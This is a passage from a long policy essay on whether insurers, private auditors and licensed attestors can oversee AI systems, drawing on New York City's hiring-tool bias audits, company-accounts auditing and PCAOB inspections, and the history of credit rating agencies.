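An insurer can lose no more than it owns. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, the average loss is $5 million a year, so it would be worth spending $1 million a year to remove the danger. An insurer with $500 million would go bankrupt if the disaster happened, but its average loss is $50,000 a year, so it would not spend $1 million a year on prevention. Most policies also cap what the insurer pays, which further reduces its incentive to prevent large disasters.

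Many smaller losses can have the same effect if they happen together. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million loss, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all 1,000 clients depend on one model and fail together, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of having to pay $1 billion. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI vision system that lets a whole production run of defective goods through before anyone notices.

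Insurers can cover larger losses by sharing risks with one another or buying insurance of their own, known as reinsurance, but there is still a limit. A government could cover losses above that limit, although insurers would then have no reason to worry about those losses unless the government charged more for riskier systems. American nuclear power combines several of these methods. Operators buy private insurance and must also contribute to a shared fund if any of them has a serious accident.

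Insurers may still reduce the risk of disasters they could never pay for, because some precautions prevent both small and large losses. Better protection against hackers, for instance, makes both customer data and dangerous models harder to steal. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen might never cause a small claim that would alert an insurer to the danger. AIUC-1 has controls on catastrophic misuse, but CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes them as requirements to "implement or document" guardrails, which is much weaker than requiring proof that the guardrails work.

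A licensed regulator could set stricter requirements without waiting for claims, since its licence would depend on meeting the government's goals and not on what it paid out. But like an insurer, it can lose only its licence and its assets. For the largest risks, a government would have to decide what level of safety to demand and check that the private regulators were enforcing it.

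## The case against relying on private attestation

Licensed private regulators can work only if a government is able to check them. Critics of private attestation often conclude that a government with that ability could examine AI systems itself. They make three separate claims: private attestation is too weak to rely on, it does harm by taking the place of regulation, and it is premature for AI.

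### Audits as comfort

Michael Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, the best-known critique of auditing in general, predates today's AI systems. It describes how auditing spread through Britain and North America beginning in the early 1980s, expanding from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment.

Power argued that audits tend to replace a hard question with an easier one about paperwork. For example, an auditor who cannot judge a surgeon's skill can still check whether the hospital has a procedure for reviewing operations and whether staff filled in the forms. The hospital learns to produce good forms, and the auditor then reports that the procedure works. Patients take this as reassurance about the surgery, and fewer people ask how good the surgeons are. Power wrote that such audits produce "comfort." He noticed that a scandal rarely discredits auditing,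 because the usual response is to demand more of it.

The same could easily happen with AI. Perhaps nobody knows whether a model could help a criminal make a pathogen, but any auditor can check that the developer has a policy on the subject, that a manager signed it, and that a committee reviewed it within the past year.

Power's argument applies less well to an examiner who tests the system itself. A laboratory that counts how often a chatbot leaks medical records answers a narrow but real question. Checking paperwork can also reveal faults, such as a safety test that nobody ran. Power thought that what auditors do matters less than how people use the idea of audit, so his theory is little help in telling a good audit from a bad one. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answered some of his critics with a model of how audit trails shape the organisations that keep them.

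### Three complaints about AI audits

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Outsider Oversight* that private AI audits are weak because companies choose and pay their auditors, the auditors often cannot see what they need to, and the standards are vague. They looked at how other fields organise outside checks and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to hold AI companies accountable. Auditors would also need a legal right of access, a body to oversee them, and reports of real incidents so they know where to look, and someone would have to act on their findings.

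For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 people who audit AI or do closely related work, and reached similar conclusions. They recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, and possibly accreditation for auditors. Langenbucher cites their survey when describing the market's small new firms, many of which specialise in one technical question or one law. Both groups of researchers want stronger audits, so they have more in common with Brundage and colleagues than with people who would abandon private auditing.

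A more radical complaint is that audits displace regulation. A legislature that might have banned or limited a risky use of AI can order an audit instead and appear to have dealt with the problem. Raji and colleagues quote the view that companies' internal audits may even be better than regulation. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) adds that traditional audit firms, standards bodies and venture capital largely drive the new industry, which gives reason to expect commercial interests to influence what counts as an audit. Better audits would not answer this complaint, because legislators would find them an even more attractive substitute for regulation.

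It is hard to prove that private attestation displaces regulation, since nobody can observe the law that a legislature would otherwise have passed. When six AI companies promised to hire auditors, President Trump did say that AI companies should police themselves. But the EU requires outside assessment of some AI systems as part of a much larger body of regulation, so outside assessment and regulation can coexist.

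Some argue that attestation is premature because even a careful examiner can establish little about an AI system. A certificate might then speed up the release of something that nobody understands. Suppose hospitals would try an uncertified diagnostic system on 1,000 patients but use a certified one on 10,000, and certification halves the chance of a dangerous fault from 4% to 2%. The expected number of patients exposed to a faulty system would still rise from 40 to 200. It would fall only if hospitals less than doubled their use of the system.

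This calculation leaves out the benefits. If the system is sound, another 9,000 patients get a better diagnosis, and a rule that kept it off the market until examiners understood it fully would harm them. The complaint is most persuasive when a system's faults could do far more harm than the system does good.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 provides the best evidence so far on compulsory private audits of AI. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law bars employers from using certain software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software.

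The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group, as well as for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If 200 men apply and the software advances 100 of them, their selection rate is 50%. If it advances 90 of 200 women, the women's rate is 45%, and their impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 0.9. American federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection process has an adverse effect on a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and failing it does not prove illegal discrimination.

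Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio. As *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, it also does not require employers to act on a disparity. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software without breaking this law, although other anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

The impact ratio can miss disparities among the highest-scoring candidates. If software gives candidates scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women did so. The women's impact ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, all ten could be men. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

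Missing data creates another problem. Suppose another 40 people applied in the first example but did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the software rejected them all, it advanced only 90 of 240 women, or 37.5%, and their true impact ratio was 0.75, not 0.9. If it advanced all 40, the women's selection rate was higher than the men's. The published ratio would be 0.9 in both cases.

### Few employers posted an audit

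*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for information from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of the sample came from a list of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results probably apply more to professional jobs than to shop or warehouse jobs.

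| Employers | Number searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The others may not have broken the law, which covers software only if the employer relies on it heavily. Under the city's rules, the software's output must be the only factor in a decision, count for more than any other factor, or overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer that gives a software score 60% of the weight and an interview 40% is covered. If it swaps those weights, it can say the law does not apply, even though the software is identical.

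Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them and do not have to disclose that decision, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, decided it was exempt or uses no such software. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They also emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York.

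Employers also had a reason to keep bad results private. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The fine for a single continuing violation can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 might help the plaintiffs.

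### What the audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit. The law requires a new audit every year, but they could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

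In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count. The finding does show that some employers publish unflattering results.

The evidence was often poor. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could fall if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, as in the example of the 40 women. On that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% if the applicants with missing data resembled the rest.

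The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so their audits reveal nothing about how the software treats people. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same software, so an employer can post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants.

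Some companies nevertheless made large claims, which are good examples of what Power meant by comfort. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

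### Weak enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem when it checked the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations.

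Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how employers published the results. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them, and it said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

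It is unclear whether the department could have investigated proactively. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to do so, while the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed but rare. Either way, complaints are a poor way to find software that applicants do not know about.

### How far New York supports the critics

New York's experience strongly supports the claim that a badly designed audit requirement is weak. The law's most damaging flaw was that it let employers decide whether they were covered, so researchers could not even estimate how many broke it. Wright and colleagues could not tell whether the law had reduced or increased discrimination.

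The lack of licensing for auditors probably made the audits worse. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A licensing body could have written standards for those decisions and expelled an auditor who relied on random scores. While the rules were still proposed, one commenter urged New York City to set "clear professional standards for auditors" (Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*).

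However, the law is a poor test of signed attestation. Because it sets no minimum ratio, an auditor can report the figures without concluding whether the software meets a standard. The result is closer to an analysis than an attestation, and the auditor runs little risk of being proved wrong. An auditor who had to sign a pass or fail, and could lose a licence over it, might have worked more carefully.

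New York's law offers less support for the other two claims. It left the existing rules against discrimination in force, so it did not obviously displace them, though Gerchick and colleagues cite research finding that industry lobbying shaped its definition of covered software. Immature science was not the main problem either, since auditors only had to divide one selection rate by another, and the four-fifths rule was well established. A requirement to audit frontier models for dangerous abilities would face the same design problems and much harder technical ones.

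### Examination by public bodies

Many critics would prefer public bodies to examine AI systems. A public examiner does not need the company's fee, can publish results that the company would rather hide, and answers to an elected government. If the law allows, the examiner can also demand evidence and keep a product off the market, as medicines regulators do.

The closest examples of public examination for frontier AI are the two government institutes that test models before release: the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. Both governments set up their institutes to work by agreement with developers, without legal powers of their own to demand a model or block its release. A developer that can refuse a test or limit what the testers see has some of the same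 influence over a public examiner as over a private one. Critics who want public examination to replace private audits would therefore need new laws as well as more testers.

The obvious reply is that governments lack the staff. In June 2025 the head of New York's enforcement department told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources when the law passed (Mayuga, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Lack of money was only part of the problem, because the Comptroller found that the department had made little use of technical experts elsewhere in the city government.

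The Comptroller's own review, however, suggests that a public body can do this work when it makes a serious attempt. Public auditors with no financial tie to the employers found 17 possible violations where the department had found one. Most of the evidence also predates a change of policy. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm, which defends companies, expects more aggressive enforcement and advises clients to list their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

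Even a well-funded department could not examine every hiring tool in a large city. It could let private auditors do the routine audits and repeat a sample of them. If inspectors chose one audit in 20 at random, an auditor with 40 clients would have about an 87% chance each year of having at least one audit repeated. There are few enough frontier developers that a government could examine all of them, but examining their systems requires more specialised staff, whom the developers also want to hire.

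Defenders of private audits also argue that a flawed audit is better than none. Without Local Law 144, researchers and the Comptroller would have had far less to examine, and might never have discovered how poor the audits were. The argument holds if readers can see the flaws. An applicant can learn something from an impact ratio of 0.9 published alongside the number of people with missing data. But one auditor published a dashboard based entirely on test data that showed every result in green for "clear". An applicant who trusted it could be worse off than one who had seen no audit.

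## Does liability make attestors careful? The record of company audits

The auditors who examined hiring software in New York risked little if they were wrong. Auditors of company accounts face lawsuits, inspections and the loss of their right to practise, so their record is probably the best evidence on whether such threats make attestors careful.

### How an audit of company accounts works

Listed companies must have a yearly audit, which lawyers call a statutory audit. Suppose the company that stores vaccines for hospitals is listed on a stock exchange and reports a yearly profit of $20 million. Its auditor first decides how large an error must be to count as material. Many auditors start from about 5% of profit, which is $1 million here, and use a lower figure for sensitive items such as payments to directors.

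The auditor then works out where a material error is most likely. A bank can confirm how much cash the company holds, but revenue from a five-year storage contract depends on the managers' judgement of how much the company has earned so far. The auditor spends most of its time on the riskier items. It tests the company's own checks, examines samples of transactions, asks customers to confirm what they owe and questions the managers' estimates.

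The audit risk model helps the auditor decide how much testing to do:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts that contain a material error. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too.

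Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of at most 5% for revenue. It puts inherent risk at 80%, because the contracts are complicated, and control risk at 50%. Detection risk can be no higher than 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. If a material error would make 3% of the invoices wrong, a random sample of 69 has about an 88% chance of including at least one wrong invoice, which is just enough. If the auditor discovers that the company's own checks do not work at all, control risk rises to 100%. Detection risk must fall to 6.25%, so the sample must grow to 92 invoices.

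These percentages are judgements, and many auditors use only "high", "medium" and "low". An auditor with a tight budget could persuade itself that the inherent risk is lower and test fewer invoices. The calculation also assumes that the auditor will recognise a wrong invoice. If managers forge the invoices and their supporting documents, checking 920 may work no better than checking 92.

The audit ends with a clean, qualified or adverse opinion, or a disclaimer. A clean opinion gives reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material error. It does not cover whether the company is a good investment, but the auditor must add a warning if it has substantial doubt that the company can survive another year.

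KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank a clean opinion 14 days before the bank collapsed in March 2023. Democrats on a US Senate subcommittee concluded that KPMG had known of at least six factors that could threaten the bank's survival (Applefeld and Jensen, *2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the U.S. Securities Laws*, 2026). KPMG rejected their report. It told Senate staff that auditors do not have to evaluate their clients' business strategies (Bloomberg Tax, *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures*, 2025). That defence is only partly persuasive, because an auditor cannot judge whether a bank will survive the year without some view of how it makes and loses money.

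Investors often expect more from an audit than the auditor undertakes to do, which accountants call the expectation gap. The gap is widest for fraud. Auditors uncover only 3% of corporate frauds, according to a figure from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners that Bloomberg Tax cites. Many of those frauds were probably too small to make the accounts materially wrong, so the figure understates how well auditors do their actual job.

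### Who can sue an auditor

A company can sue its auditor for careless work under their contract, but managers who took part in a fraud are unlikely to bring such a case on its behalf. American law also lets several other groups sue.

| Who sues | Legal basis | What decides whether the auditor is liable |
|---|---|---|
| The client | Contract | Whether the auditor was careless |
| Buyers of newly issued shares | Section 11 of the Securities Act | Whether the audited accounts were materially wrong, unless the auditor proves that it investigated reasonably |
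| Other investors | Rule 10b-5 | Whether the auditor misled them knowingly or recklessly |
| Lenders and other outsiders | State law | Often whether the auditor committed fraud or had a close relationship with them |

Section 11 is the most demanding for auditors because the auditor has to prove that it was careful. It covers only shares sold under a registration statement, the document a company files before offering them to the public. Most investors buy later from other investors and must sue under Rule 10b-5. Since 1995 they have had to present detailed facts suggesting that the auditor acted knowingly or recklessly before they can demand its internal documents, which usually contain the best evidence.

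The narrow rule for outsiders comes from the 1931 case *Ultramares v. Touche*. The accounting firm Touche certified a rubber importer's balance sheet and supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. The importer was insolvent, and one lender, Ultramares, lost its money. Cardozo warned against liability to an "indeterminate class", and the court held that Touche had owed Ultramares no duty of care, although Ultramares could still sue for fraud. Some states have since extended the duty to people the auditor knew would rely on its work.

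Investors also have to show that the audit opinion mattered. In August 2023, a federal appeals court threw out a claim against BDO over its audits of the insurer AmTrust, reasoning that audit opinions were "so general" that a reasonable investor would not depend on them. Auditors use nearly identical wording for every client, so the ruling could have protected them from many investors' claims. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, objected, and the court reversed itself in October 2024. A year later the Supreme Court declined to hear BDO's appeal.

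Claims that survive dismissal can take years to resolve. Applefeld and Jensen, whose law firm represents investors, report that Deloitte agreed in 2025 to pay $34 million in a case investors had brought in 2020 over its audits of an energy company that was building nuclear reactors. In June 2025, a judge refused to dismiss a claim against KPMG over Silicon Valley Bank, and KPMG is still fighting it.

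### Strict liability or negligence

Under a negligence rule, auditors pay only for careless work, whereas strict liability would make them pay for every material error they missed. Langenbucher reviews the debate over the two rules. Partnoy favours strict liability with limits on damages. Coffee would keep negligence for auditors and rely more on public oversight, though he has also proposed a limited form of strict liability.

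Strict liability saves courts from having to decide how much care was enough. It can also encourage auditors to improve their methods. Suppose a new tool would cost an auditor $300,000 a year and prevent an average of $500,000 in investors' losses, but no auditing standard requires it. A strictly liable auditor would buy the tool because it would otherwise have to pay for those losses, while one liable only for negligence could do without it and still win in court.

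The main objection to strict liability, which legal scholar Assaf Hamdani raised in 2003, is that it could drive away honest clients. Suppose an auditor expects two of its 100 clients to commit frauds that no reasonable audit would reveal, but cannot tell which two. Each fraud will cost it $50 million in damages, so it must raise every client's fee by $1 million. If 20 honest companies decide that a stock market listing is not worth the higher fee and leave, the increase for the remaining 80 becomes $1.25 million each, and more honest companies may leave. The two fraudulent companies stay because they expect to gain far more than that by deceiving investors.

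Capping damages at $5 million per fraud would reduce the extra fee to $100,000, but it would also give the auditor much less reason to look for fraud. Hamdani's objection is weaker if auditors can recognise risky clients and charge them more or turn them away, which they seem able to do to some extent. EY's American firm dropped more than 100 audit clients in 2024, and EY says some of the companies its member firms turned down later ran into trouble.

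A negligence rule has the opposite weakness. An auditor that suspects the accepted procedures will miss something can still be protected by the record of diligence that Partnoy complained about. The rule therefore depends on somebody keeping the procedures up to date and checking that auditors follow them.

### What Enron and Wirecard changed

Legislators have responded to large frauds mainly by supervising auditors more closely. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts in a network of partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but Andersen had already lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

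Andersen lost far more than it could have gained from Enron, as the theory of reputation predicts, but the prospect of that loss had not made it careful enough. Its collapse left only four very large audit firms. Closing another would leave many big companies struggling to find an auditor, so a regulator's threat to do so is hard to believe.

In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline auditors. The act gave control over the auditor to an audit committee of the client's board, so the managers who prepare the accounts no longer choose who checks them. It also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. Langenbucher notes that the act did not fundamentally change auditors' liability.

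Germany had a similar scandal in 2020, when the payments company Wirecard collapsed after a $2 billion fraud that its auditor, EY, had failed to stop. German law had capped the damages an auditor could owe its client. Lawmakers then raised the caps and removed them for gross negligence, but did not give investors a new right to sue.

After Wirecard and two other scandals, EY made fraud training compulsory, changed how it confirms clients' cash balances and assigned forensic specialists to some riskier audits. Joe Howie, a former EY partner, claims in a lawsuit that the firm kept ignoring signs of fraud and that its reforms were mostly publicity. EY has asked the court to dismiss the case and says he had no first-hand knowledge of fraud by any client. Even if EY's account is right, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the threat of damages and how much from regulators and bad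 publicity.

### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Inspectors choose mostly risky audits, read the working papers and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on each inspection. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence.

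| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |

An audit can be deficient even when the company's accounts are correct, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. For example, an auditor might fail to check a company's stock properly even though the company had counted it correctly. The six firms had 39 deficient audits among the 312 inspected in 2025, but only one of the 312 led a company to correct its published accounts, according to *PCAOB Inspection Reports* by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry. The low number of corrections is only partly reassuring, because it doesn't include errors that nobody has found.

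The inspection results appear to show rapid improvement. The combined deficiency rate for the four largest firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its results. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that better audits explain the whole decline. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he suggests that the PCAOB's new board or the SEC may have removed findings after the firms objected to them.

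Kramer calculates that chance alone would produce such a large drop between 2024 and 2025 only once in 14,000 times. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. As further evidence, he notes that the PCAOB dated all four firms' reports on the same day in 2025 but spread them over nine weeks in 2026, with EY's last. EY had the steepest fall, and the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a former EY partner. Kramer admits that his explanation is speculative, because the law keeps draft reports and firms' objections confidential.

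Some of the improvement was probably real. Before Logothetis took office in February 2026, the previous acting chair had already said that he expected the 2025 results to improve again, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, though proportionally less than the four largest firms. Deloitte's rate was only 4% in 2020, so there is a precedent for a very low rate.

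The improvement at the largest American firms is not part of a global trend. Worldwide, the share of inspected audits of listed companies with at least one finding rose slightly in 2025, as it has since 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. In the United States, PCAOB inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

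None of these figures can isolate the effect of inspection, because the firms also faced lawsuits throughout the period. But firms clearly care about inspection results, since KPMG would otherwise have had no reason to cheat. In 2019 it admitted that it had taken part in a scheme to cheat on its inspections, and it paid a $50 million penalty for misusing confidential PCAOB data and for cheating on training exams.

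### Weaker enforcement since 2025

Penalties have fallen since the change of administration in Washington. The PCAOB concluded 33 cases about audit work in 2025, down from 40 in 2024, and its fines in those cases halved to $17.6 million, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. Only five of the 33 came after Erica Williams, the previous chair, left in July, but this is limited evidence of a new policy because the board had concluded only ten such cases in the second half of 2024. Fines fell more sharply, and the board imposed less than 2% of the year's total after she left.

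Applefeld and Jensen count 17 SEC cases against auditors in 2023 and seven in 2024. The SEC brought no cases against audit firms in 2025. The SEC also controls the PCAOB's budget. In January 2026 it halved the board members' salaries and cut the enforcement unit's budget by 15%, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC targets auditing bad actors with new enforcement team* (2026).

Logothetis also wants PCAOB inspectors to make more use of audit firms' own assessments of which clients are risky, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This could let the PCAOB inspect more audits, but it might steer inspectors away from risks the firm overlooked. The board has also proposed dropping a rule that would make the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, as Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control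 Rules* reports.

Enforcement may recover. The SEC is setting up a team to pursue misconduct by auditors, and in November 2026 the PCAOB announced five specialist enforcement units (*All Auditor Updates*, 2026). One is a "super intelligence" unit, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026). The PCAOB oversees the auditors of listed companies and brokers, so this unit would not normally oversee auditors of AI model safety.

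For individual auditors, the threat to their careers probably matters more than the fines. The median fine for an individual was $29,000 in 2025, which a partner at a large firm could easily pay. Temporary bans averaged 2.8 years, and a quarter of the cases against individuals ended in a permanent ban. The PCAOB also revoked, temporarily or permanently, the registration of about one in five of the firms it penalised. Revocation is a believable threat to a small firm, but much less so to one of the four largest.

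### First Brands

First Brands, an American supplier of car parts, collapsed in September 2025 with more than $10 billion of debt that its complicated financing had obscured. Its auditor, BDO, had given it a clean opinion six months earlier. BDO stands by the audit, saying that it did not know about First Brands' off-balance-sheet financing and that auditors have difficulty detecting fraud when managers conceal it.

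That may be a good defence if the managers hid the debts well enough to fool a careful auditor. But if BDO overlooked signs that should have made it suspicious, the threat of a lawsuit was not enough to make it look harder. Outsiders cannot tell which is true without seeing BDO's working papers.

First Brands was privately held, so its audit fell outside the PCAOB's programme for inspecting audits of public companies. Much like Ultramares in 1931, its lenders had lent money to a company with audited accounts, and in many states they could not recover their losses from the auditor merely by showing that it had been careless. The auditor of a private company that owes billions of dollars can therefore face weaker scrutiny than the auditor of a much smaller listed company.

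### What AI auditors lack

Each of these threats is weaker for AI auditors. A developer can sue its auditor for breach of contract, but a hospital that relied on the auditor's report would often face the same difficulty as Ultramares. Small evaluators could not pay large damages anyway. In the unusual case that a developer sold shares to the public and its registration statement included an AI auditor's conclusions, with the auditor's consent, investors might be able to sue the auditor as an expert under Section 11.

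A negligence claim also requires a standard of reasonable care, and there are few standards for how long an auditor should search a model for dangerous abilities. A careless AI auditor can therefore argue that no agreed standard required more.

New firms also have less reputation to protect. Langenbucher warns that a start-up trying to establish itself may find it rational to please clients with favourable reports. A large accounting firm has more to lose, but it may also want to sell consulting services to the developer it examines. No general rule restricts this for voluntary AI audits.

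Most AI auditors don't need a licence, so regulators have none to revoke. The EU's notified bodies and California's verification organisations can lose their official status. But companies don't have to hire a Californian verification organisation, so a suspended one could keep selling similar work under another name.

The most serious gap is that no public body routinely reads AI auditors' working papers or compares the quality of their audits. An inspector who did this could find a poor audit before it caused harm, which matters because people hurt by an AI system may never trace the harm to its auditor. Inspection would also help develop standards of care, because inspectors would see how different auditors approach the same problem.

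AI audits may be easier to inspect than company audits in one respect. A PCAOB inspector reads about a stock count that took place months earlier and cannot repeat it. If a developer keeps a copy of the model and its settings, an inspector could rerun the auditor's tests and try others. The developer would have to agree to this access, or the law would have to require it. The inspector would also need a budget and a board that could withstand pressure from the audit firms and from the government that appoints the board's members.

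## Can examiners be honest when the examined pay? Credit ratings and a field experiment

Credit rating agencies, like company auditors, take fees from the companies they judge. But American investors could sue auditors long before they had much hope of suing rating agencies. The agencies' history therefore shows what paid examiners may do when they face little risk of being sued, and what happened when Congress tried to increase that risk.

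### What a rating states

The three largest agencies that grade borrowers are Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. S&P calls its grades from AAA down to BBB− "investment grade" and anything lower "speculative grade". Long-term ratings cover the next three to five years and short-term ratings cover the next year, according to Bradshaw (2021), in *Credit Rating Agencies*.

Analysts choose a grade by studying the borrower's finances, its industry and the problems it is likely to face. Most investors want grades to stay fairly stable, so agencies try not to react to every piece of news. This makes it hard for outsiders to know whether an agency that leaves a grade unchanged is waiting for better evidence or protecting a client.

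A single default does not prove that a rating was wrong. If 1,000 bonds each have a 1% chance of default, about ten should default. If 50 do, the agency was probably too generous, but investors may need years to find out.

### How borrowers came to pay

In the nineteenth century, Henry Varnum Poor, whose name survives in Standard & Poor's, wanted to warn investors about the risk of default. Rating agencies later earned their money by charging investors. In the early 1970s, Moody's and then S&P began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Investors who buy a rating can easily share it with others who haven't paid, while a company that wants everyone to see its good rating has a reason to pay.

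Regulators gave companies another reason to pay for ratings. By 1930, some Federal Reserve banks were using ratings to judge their own portfolios, and the American bank regulator was treating bonds rated BBB or higher more favourably. Some large investors are still allowed to buy only highly rated debt. Partnoy calls a rating a "regulatory licence" because a borrower needs the right grade to reach these investors, even if the grade contains no new information. He argues that companies will keep paying agencies that predict defaults badly, since legal rules effectively require them to.

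The regulatory licence weakens the argument that an examiner's reputation will keep it honest, because an agency can keep most of its customers even after losing much of its credibility. Bradshaw adds that strict rules on which agencies counted for regulatory purposes kept out competitors.

### Opinions with little liability

Until 2010, American law treated a rating much like an analysis, although many investors relied on it as an attestation. Agencies argued in court that ratings were opinions, which the US Constitution protects as free speech. According to *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang), this defence stopped most lawsuits before trial, because investors had to show that an agency knew its rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was accurate.

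An SEC regulation, Rule 436(g), also exempted the agencies from liability under Section 11, which makes auditors prove that they were careful. It did so by letting companies include a credit rating in a registration statement without the agency's consent to be named as an expert.

### The failure on mortgage securities

In the early 2000s, American banks made many "subprime" mortgage loans to people more likely than most to default. The banks often sold these loans, so they had little reason to care whether the borrowers could repay. Investment banks pooled the loans and sold investors securities that paid out from the pool. They divided the securities into layers. The lowest layer took the first losses, and the top layer lost money only after the layers below it had lost everything.

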